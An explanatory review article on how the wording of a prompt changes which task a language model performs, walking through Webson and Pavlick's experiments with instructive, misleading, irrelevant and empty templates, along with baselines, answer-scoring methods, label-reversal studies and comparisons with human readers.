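# How the wording of a prompt can make a language model do a different task

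## What a prompt, a task and a baseline are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write. It includes the instruction, any solved examples, the material to work on and any requirements for the form of the answer.

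Earlier language software usually did one task, which its engineers had chosen in advance. A language model can translate, summarize, grade or sort, and it must infer from the prompt alone which of these the user wants. Poor wording can make the model do the right task badly. It can also make the model do a different task, sometimes very well, and a user who sees only a plausible answer may not notice. Most experiments on this use small problems with checkable answers, so that researchers know what the model should have written.

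### One pair of sentences, two right answers

Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" to a question about the sentences "The cat is asleep on the warm mat" and "The cat is awake on the warm mat". If the question is whether the second sentence follows from the first, the answer is "no". If the question is whether the two share many words, the answer is "yes", because seven of the eight words match.

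Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) describes it in the usual terms. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither. Yes/no versions of the task merge the last two labels into "no".

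Both questions about the cat resemble prompts from a real experiment. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave models pairs of sentences with many different wordings placed between the two. One wording asks "Are we justified in saying that" the second sentence is true. Another asks "Are there lots of similar words in" the second sentence. Webson and Pavlick scored the answers to both with the answer key for inference.

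That design separates three tasks that coincide in ordinary use. The *intended task* is the one the user or experimenter wants done and scores the answer by, which is inference under both wordings. The *stated task* is the one the instruction literally describes, which under the second wording is comparing vocabulary. The *executed task* is the one the model's answers show it carried out. A model that answers "yes" for the cat when asked about similar words has followed the prompt exactly, but its answer is marked wrong because the intended task was inference.

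One answer rarely settles which task a model executed. A handful of well-chosen pairs can. Here the first sentence is always "The cat is asleep on the warm mat":

| Second sentence | Does it follow? | Many shared words? |
|---|---|---|
| The cat is awake on the warm mat | no | yes |
| An animal is sleeping | yes | no |
| The cat is on the warm mat | yes | yes |
| Interest rates rose in March | no | no |

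A model that compares vocabulary perfectly gets two of these four pairs right when scored on inference. A model that always answers "yes" also scores 50%, as does random guessing on average, so only the pattern of answers distinguishes the three. Only the top two rows can show which task a model is doing, because both tasks have the same answers in the bottom two. If most pairs in a dataset resembled the bottom two rows, a model could compare words throughout and still score high on inference.

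### Three ways to lose a point

Suppose the instruction clearly asks for inference and the model still fails on the sleeping cat. It may have answered "yes" because the sentences look alike, which is a *wrong-task answer*. It may have attempted inference but missed that "asleep" rules out "awake", which is a *mistake at the right task*. The output is "yes" in both cases. Or it may have written "Cats sleep for most of the day", which is an *unscorable answer* because a marker can't extract a yes or a no from it. All three lower measured accuracy by the same amount.

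An unscorable answer can also be a wrong-task answer. For example, a reply of "4" to a yes/no question can't be scored, but it strongly suggests that the model was rating something.

Some researchers sort errors this way, by hand or by machine. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a language model reads each wrong answer and assigns it a code. The code "Wrong Problem", which is separate from "Wrong Fact" and "Wrong Rule", marks answers to a different question from the one posed. It also covers answers based on a misread object or a dropped constraint, so it is broader than the category of wrong-task answers.

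A cleaner method is to keep the input fixed and change only the instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) does this by giving a model mathematics questions with an instruction to give either the correct answer or twice the correct answer. If the correct answer is 12 and the instruction is to double it, 24 is right, 12 suggests that the model did the ordinary task correctly, and 26 looks like an arithmetic slip. The paper recommends reporting competence and obedience as separate scores, which seems right because a single accuracy score would count 12 and 26 as the same failure.

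*Compliance* is the share of answers that have the requested form, and it varies widely between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program searched for answers in models' replies to a set of school science questions. It failed to find one in 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and in 0.0% of replies from the 9-billion-parameter version. The small model's accuracy on that test is therefore not a measure of how much science it knows.

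How researchers count such replies affects the result. If 60 of 100 answers are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are unreadable, accuracy is 60% with the unreadable ones in the total and 75% without them. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of models' awareness of cultural norms, kept them in the total but did not classify them as any type of error. Seventeen of its 21 models produced none. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 598 on one task, and 486 remained after two attempts at recovery, so the problem is not confined to tiny models.

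### Templates, examples and training

A *template* is the fixed wording of a prompt, with slots where the experimenter inserts each input. The template that Dikaios and colleagues used for inference begins with "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?", followed by an instruction to answer with a single lowercase word from a list, and then slots for the two sentences. Inserting a thousand sentence pairs, one pair at a time, produces a thousand prompts.

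*Target words* are the words that stand for the classes in the model's answer. The natural choice is "yes" for entailment and "no" for everything else, but the experimenter can choose others. Webson and Pavlick also tried "cat" for entailment and "dog" for non-entailment. They combined more than 30 templates with 13 sets of target words.

A *zero-shot* prompt contains no solved examples, so the instruction and the input alone must convey the task. In *few-shot* work, the model gets a small number of solved examples in one of two ways. The experimenter may put them in the prompt and leave the model unchanged, which is also called in-context learning or priming, or may briefly train the model on them, which changes its parameters. Webson and Pavlick used the first method with GPT-3, a very large model at the time, and the second with smaller models, which they trained on between 4 and 256 examples.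 Either way, the examples give the model evidence about the task that does not depend on the instruction.

*Instruction tuning* is further training on many tasks, each described in words, so that the model learns to follow descriptions of tasks it was not trained on. T0, a 2021 model that appears often in this literature, was trained this way on over 60 datasets, reformatted with hundreds of handwritten prompts. Its developers left out all inference datasets, so inference is a fair test of whether T0 can perform a new task from its description.

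### Labels and numbers

Both questions about the cat are *classification* tasks, in which the model must choose one of a fixed set of labels. The usual score is accuracy, the share of inputs for which the chosen label matches the answer key.

In *regression* the model must predict a number on a scale. Someone might ask how similar in meaning the two cat sentences are, from 0 to 5, and compare the reply with the average rating that people gave. Accuracy is a poor score for this, since a prediction of 2.9 where people said 3 would count as plain wrong. The common measure is the mean squared error,

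$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for input $i$, $y_i$ is the true value and $n$ is the number of inputs. If people rate one pair 3 and another 1, and the model predicts 4 and 1.5, the squared errors are 1 and 0.25 and their mean is 0.625. Lower is better. The squaring makes one large miss cost more than several small ones.

### What a score has to beat

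An accuracy figure means little without a *baseline*, the score that a trivial method would get on the same task. The simplest baseline is *chance*, the expected score of random guessing, which is 50% with two labels and 33% with three. Another is the score from always giving the *most common label*, which also doesn't require reading the input.

Whether an accuracy of 55% is good depends on what a constant answer would score. On 99 questions with three labels, 33 of each, a constant answer scores 33%, so 55% shows that the model has learned a good deal. On 100 yes/no questions of which 62 have the answer "yes", a program that prints "yes" every time scores 62%, so a model that scores 55% does worse than a program that ignores the questions.

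Real datasets differ in this way. For each of the eight language tests in *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report the score from always giving the most common label. This score is 62.3% on BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and 50.3% on RTE, the two-label inference test that Webson and Pavlick used. So 55% is worse than a constant answer on BoolQ and better than one on RTE. The margin on RTE isn't convincing, though, because its test set has only 300 pairs, and luck alone typically moves a guesser's score by about three points.

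A higher score can be less impressive than a lower one. Llama 3.2, the weakest model that Dikaios and colleagues tested, scored 50.4% on MNLI, where the three labels are equally common, so always giving the same answer would score about 33%. It scored 61.4% on SciTail, where always answering "neutral" would score 63.3%.

A model can also score above one baseline and below the other. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about the grammar of 2,660 languages. Random guessing would have scored 23.4%. GPT-4o scored 36.7%, and the other two models scored between that and chance. Always choosing the most frequent value of each grammatical feature would have scored 53.9%. This comparison shows that beating chance is a low bar, though it is a little harsh on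 a zero-shot model, because the prompt doesn't show how often each answer is right.

Chance is even easier to beat when a researcher tries many prompts and reports the best result. If ten people each guess at random on 100 yes/no questions, the best score will be about 58 on average. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, therefore propose using the expected best score of several random guessers as the baseline. When they chose the best examples for six models on 16 tasks, more than a fifth of the few-shot results that beat ordinary chance did not beat this baseline.

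For regression, a baseline that ignores the input can always predict the average of the true values. If these are 1, 3 and 5, it predicts 3 each time, with squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, a mean of about 2.67. A model with a mean squared error of 3 does worse than this baseline.

None of these baselines isolates the effect of the instruction. To measure that effect, an experimenter needs the same model's scores with an *empty instruction* (the input alone) and with a well-worded one. Suppose a model scores 54% with the input alone and 72% with a good instruction. If it scores 70% with a misleading instruction, that is only 2 points lower than with the good instruction and 16 points higher than with none. Both comparisons matter because models often score well under wrong instructions.

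When an instruction is misleading, it is also useful to calculate what a perfectly obedient model would score. Webson and Pavlick do this for a template that asks whether the text is grammatically correct. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so an obedient model would always answer "yes". Scored against the correct answers for the inference task, it would get 52.7% on the pairs they used.

### Reading the model's choice

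There are two common ways to turn a model's output into a label. One is to let the model write and then search the text for a target word. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this method. If exactly one of the labels occurs in the text, that label is taken as the answer. If none or several occur, the output counts as no answer. This method exposes outputs that can't be scored, but it can also misjudge good answers. For example, "There is no doubt that it follows" means "yes" but contains the word "no".

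The other way is to compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word, without having it write an answer, and count the higher as its choice. This always returns a label, whatever the model would have written. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.004 and "no" 0.001. The method returns "yes", and if the experimenter rescales the two probabilities to add up to one, "yes" gets 80% and "no" 20%, although the model had put 99.5% of its probability on other words.

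*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the model Qwen3-4B answered a question that the prompt only quoted. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. The model put practically all its probability on "A", its answer to the quoted question, and about five trillionths on the five permitted numbers together. A scorer that compares only the probabilities of those five numbers still produces a forecast.

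The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the permitted answers before trusting the comparison. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can tell human from machine writing, excluded from its statistical comparisons any condition in which the two permitted answers together had less than 30% of the probability. Even when the total is high, the comparison can still be wrong if the scorer reads only the first word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which such a scorer counts as answer A.

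Webson and Pavlick compared the probabilities of the target words, such as "yes" and "no", and counted an answer as correct whenever the right word was more likely than the wrong one. They could therefore score every answer, even when the model's most likely next word was neither.

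## Instructive, irrelevant, misleading and empty instructions compared

By 2021 many researchers explained why prompts work by comparing models to people. A person who sees two sentences and must answer 0 or 1 needs a lot of trial and error to learn which answers earn a reward, but can start at once if asked "Does the second sentence follow from the first?" If the words of a prompt help a model in the same way, a correct description of the task should work better than a wrong one, and writing good prompts should take some expertise.

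Webson and Pavlick tested this belief in an experiment whose categories of instruction later researchers adopted. The paper appeared online in 2021 and in conference proceedings in 2022, and the models it tested are now several generations old. A model that uses instructions as people do should score higher when given a description of the task than when given a description of a different task, unrelated text, or no instruction.

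### Five categories of template

The experiment used 31 templates for natural language inference on the RTE dataset.

| Category | Templates | What the fixed text does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | describes inference | Suppose PREMISE Can we infer that "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | describes a task related to inference | PREMISE Can that be paraphrased as: "HYPOTHESIS"? |
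| Extremely misleading | 5 | describes an unrelated task | PREMISE Is this a sports news? HYPOTHESIS |
| Irrelevant | 5 | describes no task | PREMISE Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Empty ("null" in the paper) | 6 | there is none | PREMISE HYPOTHESIS |

A moderately misleading template is a fair test only if the related task has different answers from inference. To check this, one of the researchers labelled 30 training pairs by hand. The hypothesis followed from the premise in 17 of them, but only one pair was a paraphrase. A model that followed the template and looked for paraphrases would have answered "yes" once and "no" 29 times. It would have got 14 of the 30 right, or 47%, when scored on inference.

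Webson and Pavlick wrote all the templates before they saw any scores, so they could not pick wordings that suited their argument. They always used "yes" and "no" as the target words when comparing templates.

The smallest model was ALBERT, which has 235 million parameters and fills in a blank in a text. Four of the six empty templates were used only with ALBERT because they put the blank somewhere other than the end. The other models were T5, a general-purpose model from Google, in three sizes; T0, an instruction-tuned version of T5, in two sizes; T0++, which was trained on more datasets than T0; and GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Memory limits restricted the 11-billion-parameter models to 16 examples instead of up to 256, and GPT-3's prompt had room for only 16.

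### Results with a few examples

For each model, Webson and Pavlick tested whether instructive templates gave significantly higher scores than each of the other categories. "Yes" in this table means that the instructive templates scored significantly higher.

| Model | Parameters | Examples | Better than moderately misleading? | Better than extremely misleading? | Better than irrelevant? | Better than empty? |
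|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 3 billion | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| T0 | 11 billion | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| T0++ | 11 billion | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ALBERT | 235 million | 4–256 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T5 | 770 million | 4–256 | no | no | no | no |
| T5 | 3 billion | 4–256 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T0 | 3 billion | 4–256 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T5 | 11 billion | 16 | yes | yes | no | yes |
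| T0 | 11 billion | 16 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T0++ | 11 billion | 16 | yes | no | no | yes |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 16 | no | no | no | yes |

Once models had examples, they never did significantly better with a description of the task than with an irrelevant remark about zoning. Misleading instructions did more harm, but models differed in whether they did worse with instructions for related or unrelated tasks. Webson and Pavlick write that every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one misleading category. Their tests contradict this for T5 with 770 million parameters, for GPT-3, and for the smaller T0 without examples.

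A "no" in the table can also mean that the test was too weak to detect a difference. The median accuracies at 16 examples, in percent, show where this matters:

| Model | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion | 66.8 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 64.3 | 55.6 |
| T0, 11 billion | 79.4 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 69.9 |
| T0++ | 83.2 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 75.1 |
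| GPT-3 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | below 50 |

T0 and T0++ scored within half a point of each other with instructive and irrelevant templates, which supports the claim of no practical difference. GPT-3 scored four points higher with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. That comparison used ten instructive templates and five irrelevant ones, each run once because of the cost, so it could easily have failed to detect a real advantage of that size. The results for the smallest T5 provide little evidence because its median at 16 examples was 57% even with instructive templates, so it had hardly learned the task under any wording.

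The examples explain much of the similarity. With no examples, T0++ had a median accuracy of 82% with instructive templates and 51% with irrelevant ones. After training on 16 examples, both medians were 83%. A few-shot test is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model can use an instruction, since the model can learn the task from the examples instead.

The few-shot scores are also somewhat too high, because Webson and Pavlick kept the version of each model they trained that was most accurate on the same pairs they used for the reported score. This affects all categories, so comparisons between templates are safer than comparisons with chance.

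However, examples did not make up for a missing instruction. The smaller T0 scored almost the same with instructive and irrelevant templates from 8 examples onward, and at 128 examples the medians were 83.0% and 82.3%. With empty templates it reached only 72.4%. So an unrelated sentence about zoning or fish stock helped the model learn inference, which is odd if only the sentence's meaning matters.

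Punctuation seems to be part of the explanation. The irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks with a question mark after it, and the empty ones did not. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks from the irrelevant templates, the scores of ALBERT and the smaller T0 fell substantially, but those of T5 with 3 billion parameters did not. A quoted statement followed by a question mark, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers, looks like a question about whether the statement is true, so the "irrelevant" templates did contain some information about the task.

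Results on other datasets were similar. On ANLI, a much harder inference test with three labels, ALBERT needed hundreds of examples to get clearly above chance. At 1,024 examples, its median was 55.6% with both instructive and irrelevant templates. On the Winograd schemas, where the task is to decide what a pronoun refers to, T0 without examples scored between 54% and 67% with proper questions. When asked instead whether the pronoun "ate cakes with" or "married" the person named, it scored between 57% and 63%. This is weak evidence that T0 worked out the pronouns anyway, because five of the eight misleading questions gave exactly the same score, 63.5%, which suggests that the model was repeating one answer.

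### Results with no examples

Without examples, most models scored barely above chance with any template. GPT-3 matched its published score on RTE only with the exact prompt from its developers' paper, and it scored at chance with every other prompt, including the instructive ones. Only the T0 family scored well enough to allow a meaningful comparison of the templates.

The smaller T0 hardly distinguished good instructions from misleading ones. With a template that asked whether the paragraph starts with "the", it scored 69.7%, higher than with nine of the ten instructive templates. T0++ behaved more as the analogy with people predicts, and it is the only model in the table of tests for which instructive templates beat all four alternatives.

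Even so, T0++ scored high under some bad instructions. With "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two sentences, it scored 78%, the same as with the proper instruction "Are we justified in saying". A model that followed the grammar instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%, about 25 points lower. The answers of T0++ varied with whether the hypothesis followed from the premise, even though the question was about grammar. In the terms of the previous section, the executed task was much closer to inference than to judging grammar.

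This comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, though, because "Is that grammatically correct?" was the best of the five extremely misleading templates for T0++ and "Are we justified in saying" was the worst of the ten instructive ones. The median was 82% for instructive templates, 73% for moderately misleading ones and 65% for extremely misleading ones.

Some instructions produced about the score expected from a model that followed them. When asked "Is this French?" about English text, T0++ scored 48.4%, and always answering "no" would score 47.3%. But random guessing would score about 50%, so accuracy alone can't show that T0++ was following the instruction. The 11-billion-parameter T0 scored 52.7% with the same question, which is the score for always answering "yes", so it may have been doing neither inference nor identifying the language.

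Webson and Pavlick's other well-known figure is 72%. T0++ got this score when the text between the sentences was a remark that "Inflections are annoying" and that Middle English fortunately got rid of most of them. The remark contains no instruction, so there is no obedient score to compare it with. Always answering "yes" would score 52.7%, and T0++ beat that baseline by almost 20 points. This too was the best result in its category. T0++ scored between 48% and 51% with the remarks about zoning, the mathematician Gauss and fish stock.

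These individual results support a narrower claim than the few-shot averages seem to. An instruction-tuned model could sometimes perform inference when the prompt described something else or nothing, and whether it did depended strongly on the wording. Whether this counts against the model's understanding of instructions is a separate question that depends partly on how people respond to the same prompts.

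### Changing the words of the answer

Webson and Pavlick also kept the template fixed and varied the target words. Their 13 pairs included "yes" and "no", six pairs with a similar meaning such as "true" and "false", three arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and three reversed pairs. With a reversed pair, the model has to answer "no" when the hypothesis follows from the premise and "yes" when it doesn't.

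The choice of answer words mattered far more than the instruction. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, median accuracy was 22.2 points higher for "yes/no" than for "no/yes". The median for all instructive templates, also with 32 examples, was only 7 points higher than for empty ones. Models also learned more slowly with pairs close in meaning to "yes/no", such as "agree/disagree" or "good/bad", and did not catch up until 256 examples.

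The smaller T0 learned substantially faster from a misleading question with natural answers than from a good question with arbitrary ones. The misleading question was whether the paragraph starts with "the", and the answers were "yes" and "no". The good question was whether the hypothesis is true given the passage, and the answers were "cat" and "dog". With arbitrary answers, models often had trouble reaching a median of 60% even after 64 examples.

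Webson and Pavlick conclude that the target words override the meaning of the instruction. The comparison shows that a good question is not enough, but it is uneven because the "cat/dog" prompt doesn't state that "cat" means "it follows". The model must learn this code from the examples, whereas with "yes" and "no" it only needs to learn which question it is answering. A fairer test would state the code in the prompt.

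Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a test of this kind with political texts. Researchers who classify such texts give each category a name and a written definition. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the definitions so that each was paired with the wrong name. If the definition of a march is paired with the name "rally", for example, a model that follows the prompt should call marches rallies.

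Models mostly did not follow the new definitions. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the original label for 55.8% of texts and the label that the new definitions required for 10.8%. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the original label for 57.0% and the required one for 24.5% in a smaller test. The original label was more common than the required one for all four models and all three collections of texts, though many answers matched neither. Further training on correctly labelled texts made models keep to the original labels more often and did not reliably make them follow the new definitions.

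Examples were again more effective than descriptions. In another test, Mishra and colleagues kept the rearranged definitions and added solved examples. Mistral-7B's agreement with the new definitions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.02 when the examples used the old labels and between 0.49 and 0.70 when the same examples were relabelled to match the definitions. So the model could use a label in an unfamiliar way, but a definition alone seldom made it do so.

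Krishna Kumar (2025) ran a newer test of reversed labels in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. Eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters were given solved examples in which, for instance, positive film reviews had the label "NEG" and negative ones "POS". With eight correctly labelled examples, Llama-3.1-8B classified 92.5% of one set of reviews correctly. With eight reversed ones, it gave the true label for 47.4% and the reversed label for 52.6%, so it followed neither scheme consistently.

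The paper's main result, that models override the usual meaning of a label 0% of the time, is not evidence about the models. The paper counts an override only if an answer matches both the true label and the reversed one, which are always different, so the rate had to be zero. The accuracies are more informative. On reviews, one reversed example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. These results don't show whether more examples would have completed the reversal.

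### Repetitions on newer models

The first follow-up studies had mixed results. *GrIPS* (2022) presents a program that searches for better instructions by editing them. It reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT models did better with instructions specific to the task. For the older GPT-2 XL, however, one edit raised accuracy even though it made the instruction incoherent and misleading.

Webson and Pavlick, with two co-authors, published the closest repetition in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They tested T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 22 of the prompts, lightly edited, without examples. For the misleading prompts, they used only premise-hypothesis pairs for which the stated task and inference have different answers, which the original design did not ensure. In one pair, the premise is that a male rabbit is a buck and a female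 rabbit is a doe, and the hypothesis is that a female rabbit is a buck. The sentences share many words, but the second does not follow from the first.

With such pairs, a high score on inference means the model is not answering the stated question. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to perform inference whatever the prompt asked for, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 performed the stated task more often, but its behaviour varied widely between instructions. When the prompt asked whether two sentences have the same meaning, GPT-4 and T0++ gave the inference answer every time, and GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 gave it 60% of the time. Each of these figures comes from only five pairs, so the general tendency is more reliable than any single figure.

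The remark about Middle English still did little harm. With it, T0++ and Flan-T5 scored 83% on inference, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. Webson and colleagues chose easy pairs and used 12 per instruction, so these scores cannot be compared with the earlier 72%.

No one appears to have repeated the full comparison of the five categories on models from 2025 or 2026, though several recent experiments cover one category each.

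The closest study of misleading instructions is *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, which tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a 2026 model family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Besides doubling mathematics answers, its instructions include choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice test and reporting the opposite of a text's sentiment. The answer key stays the same, as in the 2021 experiment, so a high score under an altered instruction shows that the model ignored the instruction.

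On a reading test, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the right option 70.2% of the time when asked for it and 69.0% of the time when asked for a wrong one. Webson and Pavlick found the same pattern in models five years older. Among questions that a model could answer correctly, the share for which it still gave the right option when told not to fell with model size, from 96% at 0.8 billion parameters to 81% at 4 billion, 25% at 9 billion and 4% at 27 billion.

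The improvement was less steady elsewhere. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model failed to double its answer in 18% of cases, compared with only 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The wording of the altered instruction also mattered a lot for mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the request for the opposite sentiment 57% of the time on average over three wordings. The standard deviation was 47 points, so the model must have followed at least one wording almost always and ignored another almost always.

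In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) studied irrelevant instructions. They had a language model write prompts about things like tone, ritual or persona, and filtered out any that contained words related to the task. They scored 24 candidates on training questions, had the same model write variations of the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. They then measured the best prompt's accuracy on new questions.

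Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with the winning prompts across seven tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. It averaged 60.1% with the best of seven standard general-purpose prompts, and 68.0% with prompts from a program that optimizes them using knowledge of the task. The two smallest models did slightly worse with the unrelated prompts than with the best standard prompt.

These prompts differ from Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant instructions of 2021, which were written without seeing any scores, because Batorski and colleagues selected theirs for accuracy. The prompts also still told the model to answer the user's question, and a mathematics problem makes the task plain, while two bare sentences do not. The main comparison has no score for the question alone, so it doesn't show how much the unrelated text added. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with prompts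 made mostly of gibberish and 54.4% with coherent ones, so the subject of the unrelated text was evidently not what helped.

A prompt selected for one task could greatly reduce accuracy on another. OLMo-3-7B, another open model, solved 89.7% of school arithmetic problems with the unrelated prompt selected for them, but 14.2% with one selected for medical questions. One possible reason is that the medical questions are multiple-choice, so a prompt selected for them may lead the model to answer with a letter instead of a number.

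The same study found some evidence that a large model does use the meaning of an instruction. When told directly to give only prime numbers as answers to arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5-27B did so 65.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the best unrelated prompt that the search found for this purpose. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the figures were 13.8% and 15.0%, so the direct instruction had no advantage.

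Lim and Lim (2025) tested empty instructions in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*. They gave 17 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions without the usual instruction to pick an option and reply with only its label. Removing the instruction lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points when the options were labelled with ordinary numbers, 5.7 with letters and 10.8 with Roman numerals.

The larger drops probably came from answers in the wrong form, not from failures to recognize the task. Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly the right label. Under this rule, even with the full instruction, Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters scored 63.6% with numbered options and 0.0% with lettered ones on the same questions. Much of the missing instruction's role had been to specify the form of the answer. The small loss with numbered options suggests that these models could usually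 infer the task from a question and four choices, which indicate the task far more clearly than a premise and a hypothesis do.

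## Does success under a misleading instruction show a failure to understand?

T0++ scored 78% on inference when the prompt asked whether a sentence was grammatical. Webson and Pavlick took results like this as evidence about how models use instructions. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A reader who understands instructions scores higher with a good instruction than with a misleading one, an irrelevant one or none.
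2. The models mostly did not.
3. So the models do not use instructions as people do.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first is a claim about people, and Webson and Pavlick tested only models. They wrote that it is "difficult to imagine a human scoring 72%" on inference when the only text between the sentences is the remark about Middle English.

They also argued from single cases. Even if good instructions work better on average, a high score on inference is hard to explain when the prompt asks about grammar, if the model reads the prompt as a person would. For this argument, they had to assume only that people given the same prompt would score low on inference.

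The reasoning follows earlier work in which models still did well at inference when the words of each sentence were shuffled, while people did not. A model that succeeds where people fail is probably doing the task differently. The argument therefore depends on people failing.

Webson and Pavlick said that accuracy can't measure understanding directly. They treated a difference in accuracy between good and bad instructions as necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

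### Lack of skill and lack of compliance

A person who understands instructions can still score the same with a good one as with a bad one, because the task is too hard or because they ignore the instruction. Webson and Pavlick replied to both of these objections to their second premise.

They accepted that lack of skill was a problem for models with neither instruction tuning nor examples, so they relied mainly on few-shot tests. The models could clearly do the task in those tests, but the examples also revealed what the task was. Only the tests of T0 models without examples avoid both problems, and the second premise fits the larger of these models poorly.

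A subtler objection is that the models never did inference and only used shortcuts, such as counting shared words, so an instruction to do inference would make no difference. Webson and Pavlick answered that their models did reasonably well on HANS, a dataset designed so that such shortcuts give wrong answers.

A model that ignored the prompt would score the same with every category of template, but models generally learned faster with instructive and irrelevant templates than with misleading and empty ones. This shows that the text affected learning, but not that its meaning did, since punctuation explained part of the difference for some models.

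A later experiment separates the meaning of an instruction from the mere presence of text. Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, gave ten models four solved examples of each of ten tasks. The full prompt also had a description of the task and a short question after each example. In another version, random words of the same total length replaced the description and the questions. These are average scores for four of the models:

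| Model | Examples only | With random words | With real instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 40.8 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 49.1 | 48.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama-2-chat, 70 billion | 48.8 | 52.7 | 63.4 |

GPT2-xl gained 12 points from gibberish and almost nothing more from real instructions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 gained 15 points from real instructions but nothing from gibberish. So the second premise is a good description of the small model but not of the large ones.

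Instruction tuning matters as well as size. Random words lowered OPT-30B's score by about 5 points, but they lowered the score of an instruction-tuned version of the same model by about 18. Webson and Pavlick had worried that instruction tuning made T0 less sensitive to the meaning of prompts, but here it had the opposite effect.

### Pairs with opposite right answers

Webson and colleagues tested the first premise by giving people the same prompts that the four models received. In the misleading prompts, the right answer to the stated task is always the opposite of the right answer to the inference task.

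One of their misleading instructions asks whether the first sentence means the same as the second. For this instruction, they looked for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first but is beside its main point. Suppose the first sentence is "The bakery on Mill Street, which opened in 1990, burned down last night" and the second is "The bakery on Mill Street opened in 1990". The second follows from the first but does not mean the same thing, so the correct answer is "yes" for inference and "no" for the question as stated. A reader's answer therefore suggests which of the two tasks they did.

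With such pairs, a reader who always does inference scores 100% on inference, one who always does the stated task scores 0%, and one who guesses scores about 50%.

The method works only if the reader can do both tasks, so Webson and colleagues chose easy pairs by hand. But all five pairs for a given misleading instruction have the same answers. For the question about meaning, the inference answer is always "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect inference score without doing inference. T0++ and GPT-4 both got a perfect score on this template, but their scores alone don't show that they did inference. A tendency across all ten misleading templates is better evidence, because the inference answer is "yes" for some of them and "no" for others.

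The study used 194 items, each consisting of a template with one pair of sentences inserted:

| Category | Templates | Pairs per template | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Misleading | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Empty | 2 | 12 | 24 |

Webson and colleagues collected 597 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. At least three people answered each item. Participants saw one test item first, so that they couldn't work out the task from earlier items. They then saw four control items. Two had a misleading instruction, to check that the person could do the stated task, and two had a good inference instruction.

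The researchers excluded 93 participants who finished all five items in less than about 33 seconds, which left 504. When they included the fast participants, the scores in all categories moved towards 50%, as they would if those participants had clicked at random, but the main pattern remained.

### How people responded

People mostly did inference when asked to and mostly did the stated task when the instruction was misleading. On the question about whether the meaning was the same, people scored 0 on inference, while every model scored at least 0.6. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 was closest to people, and T0++ and Flan-T5 were furthest.

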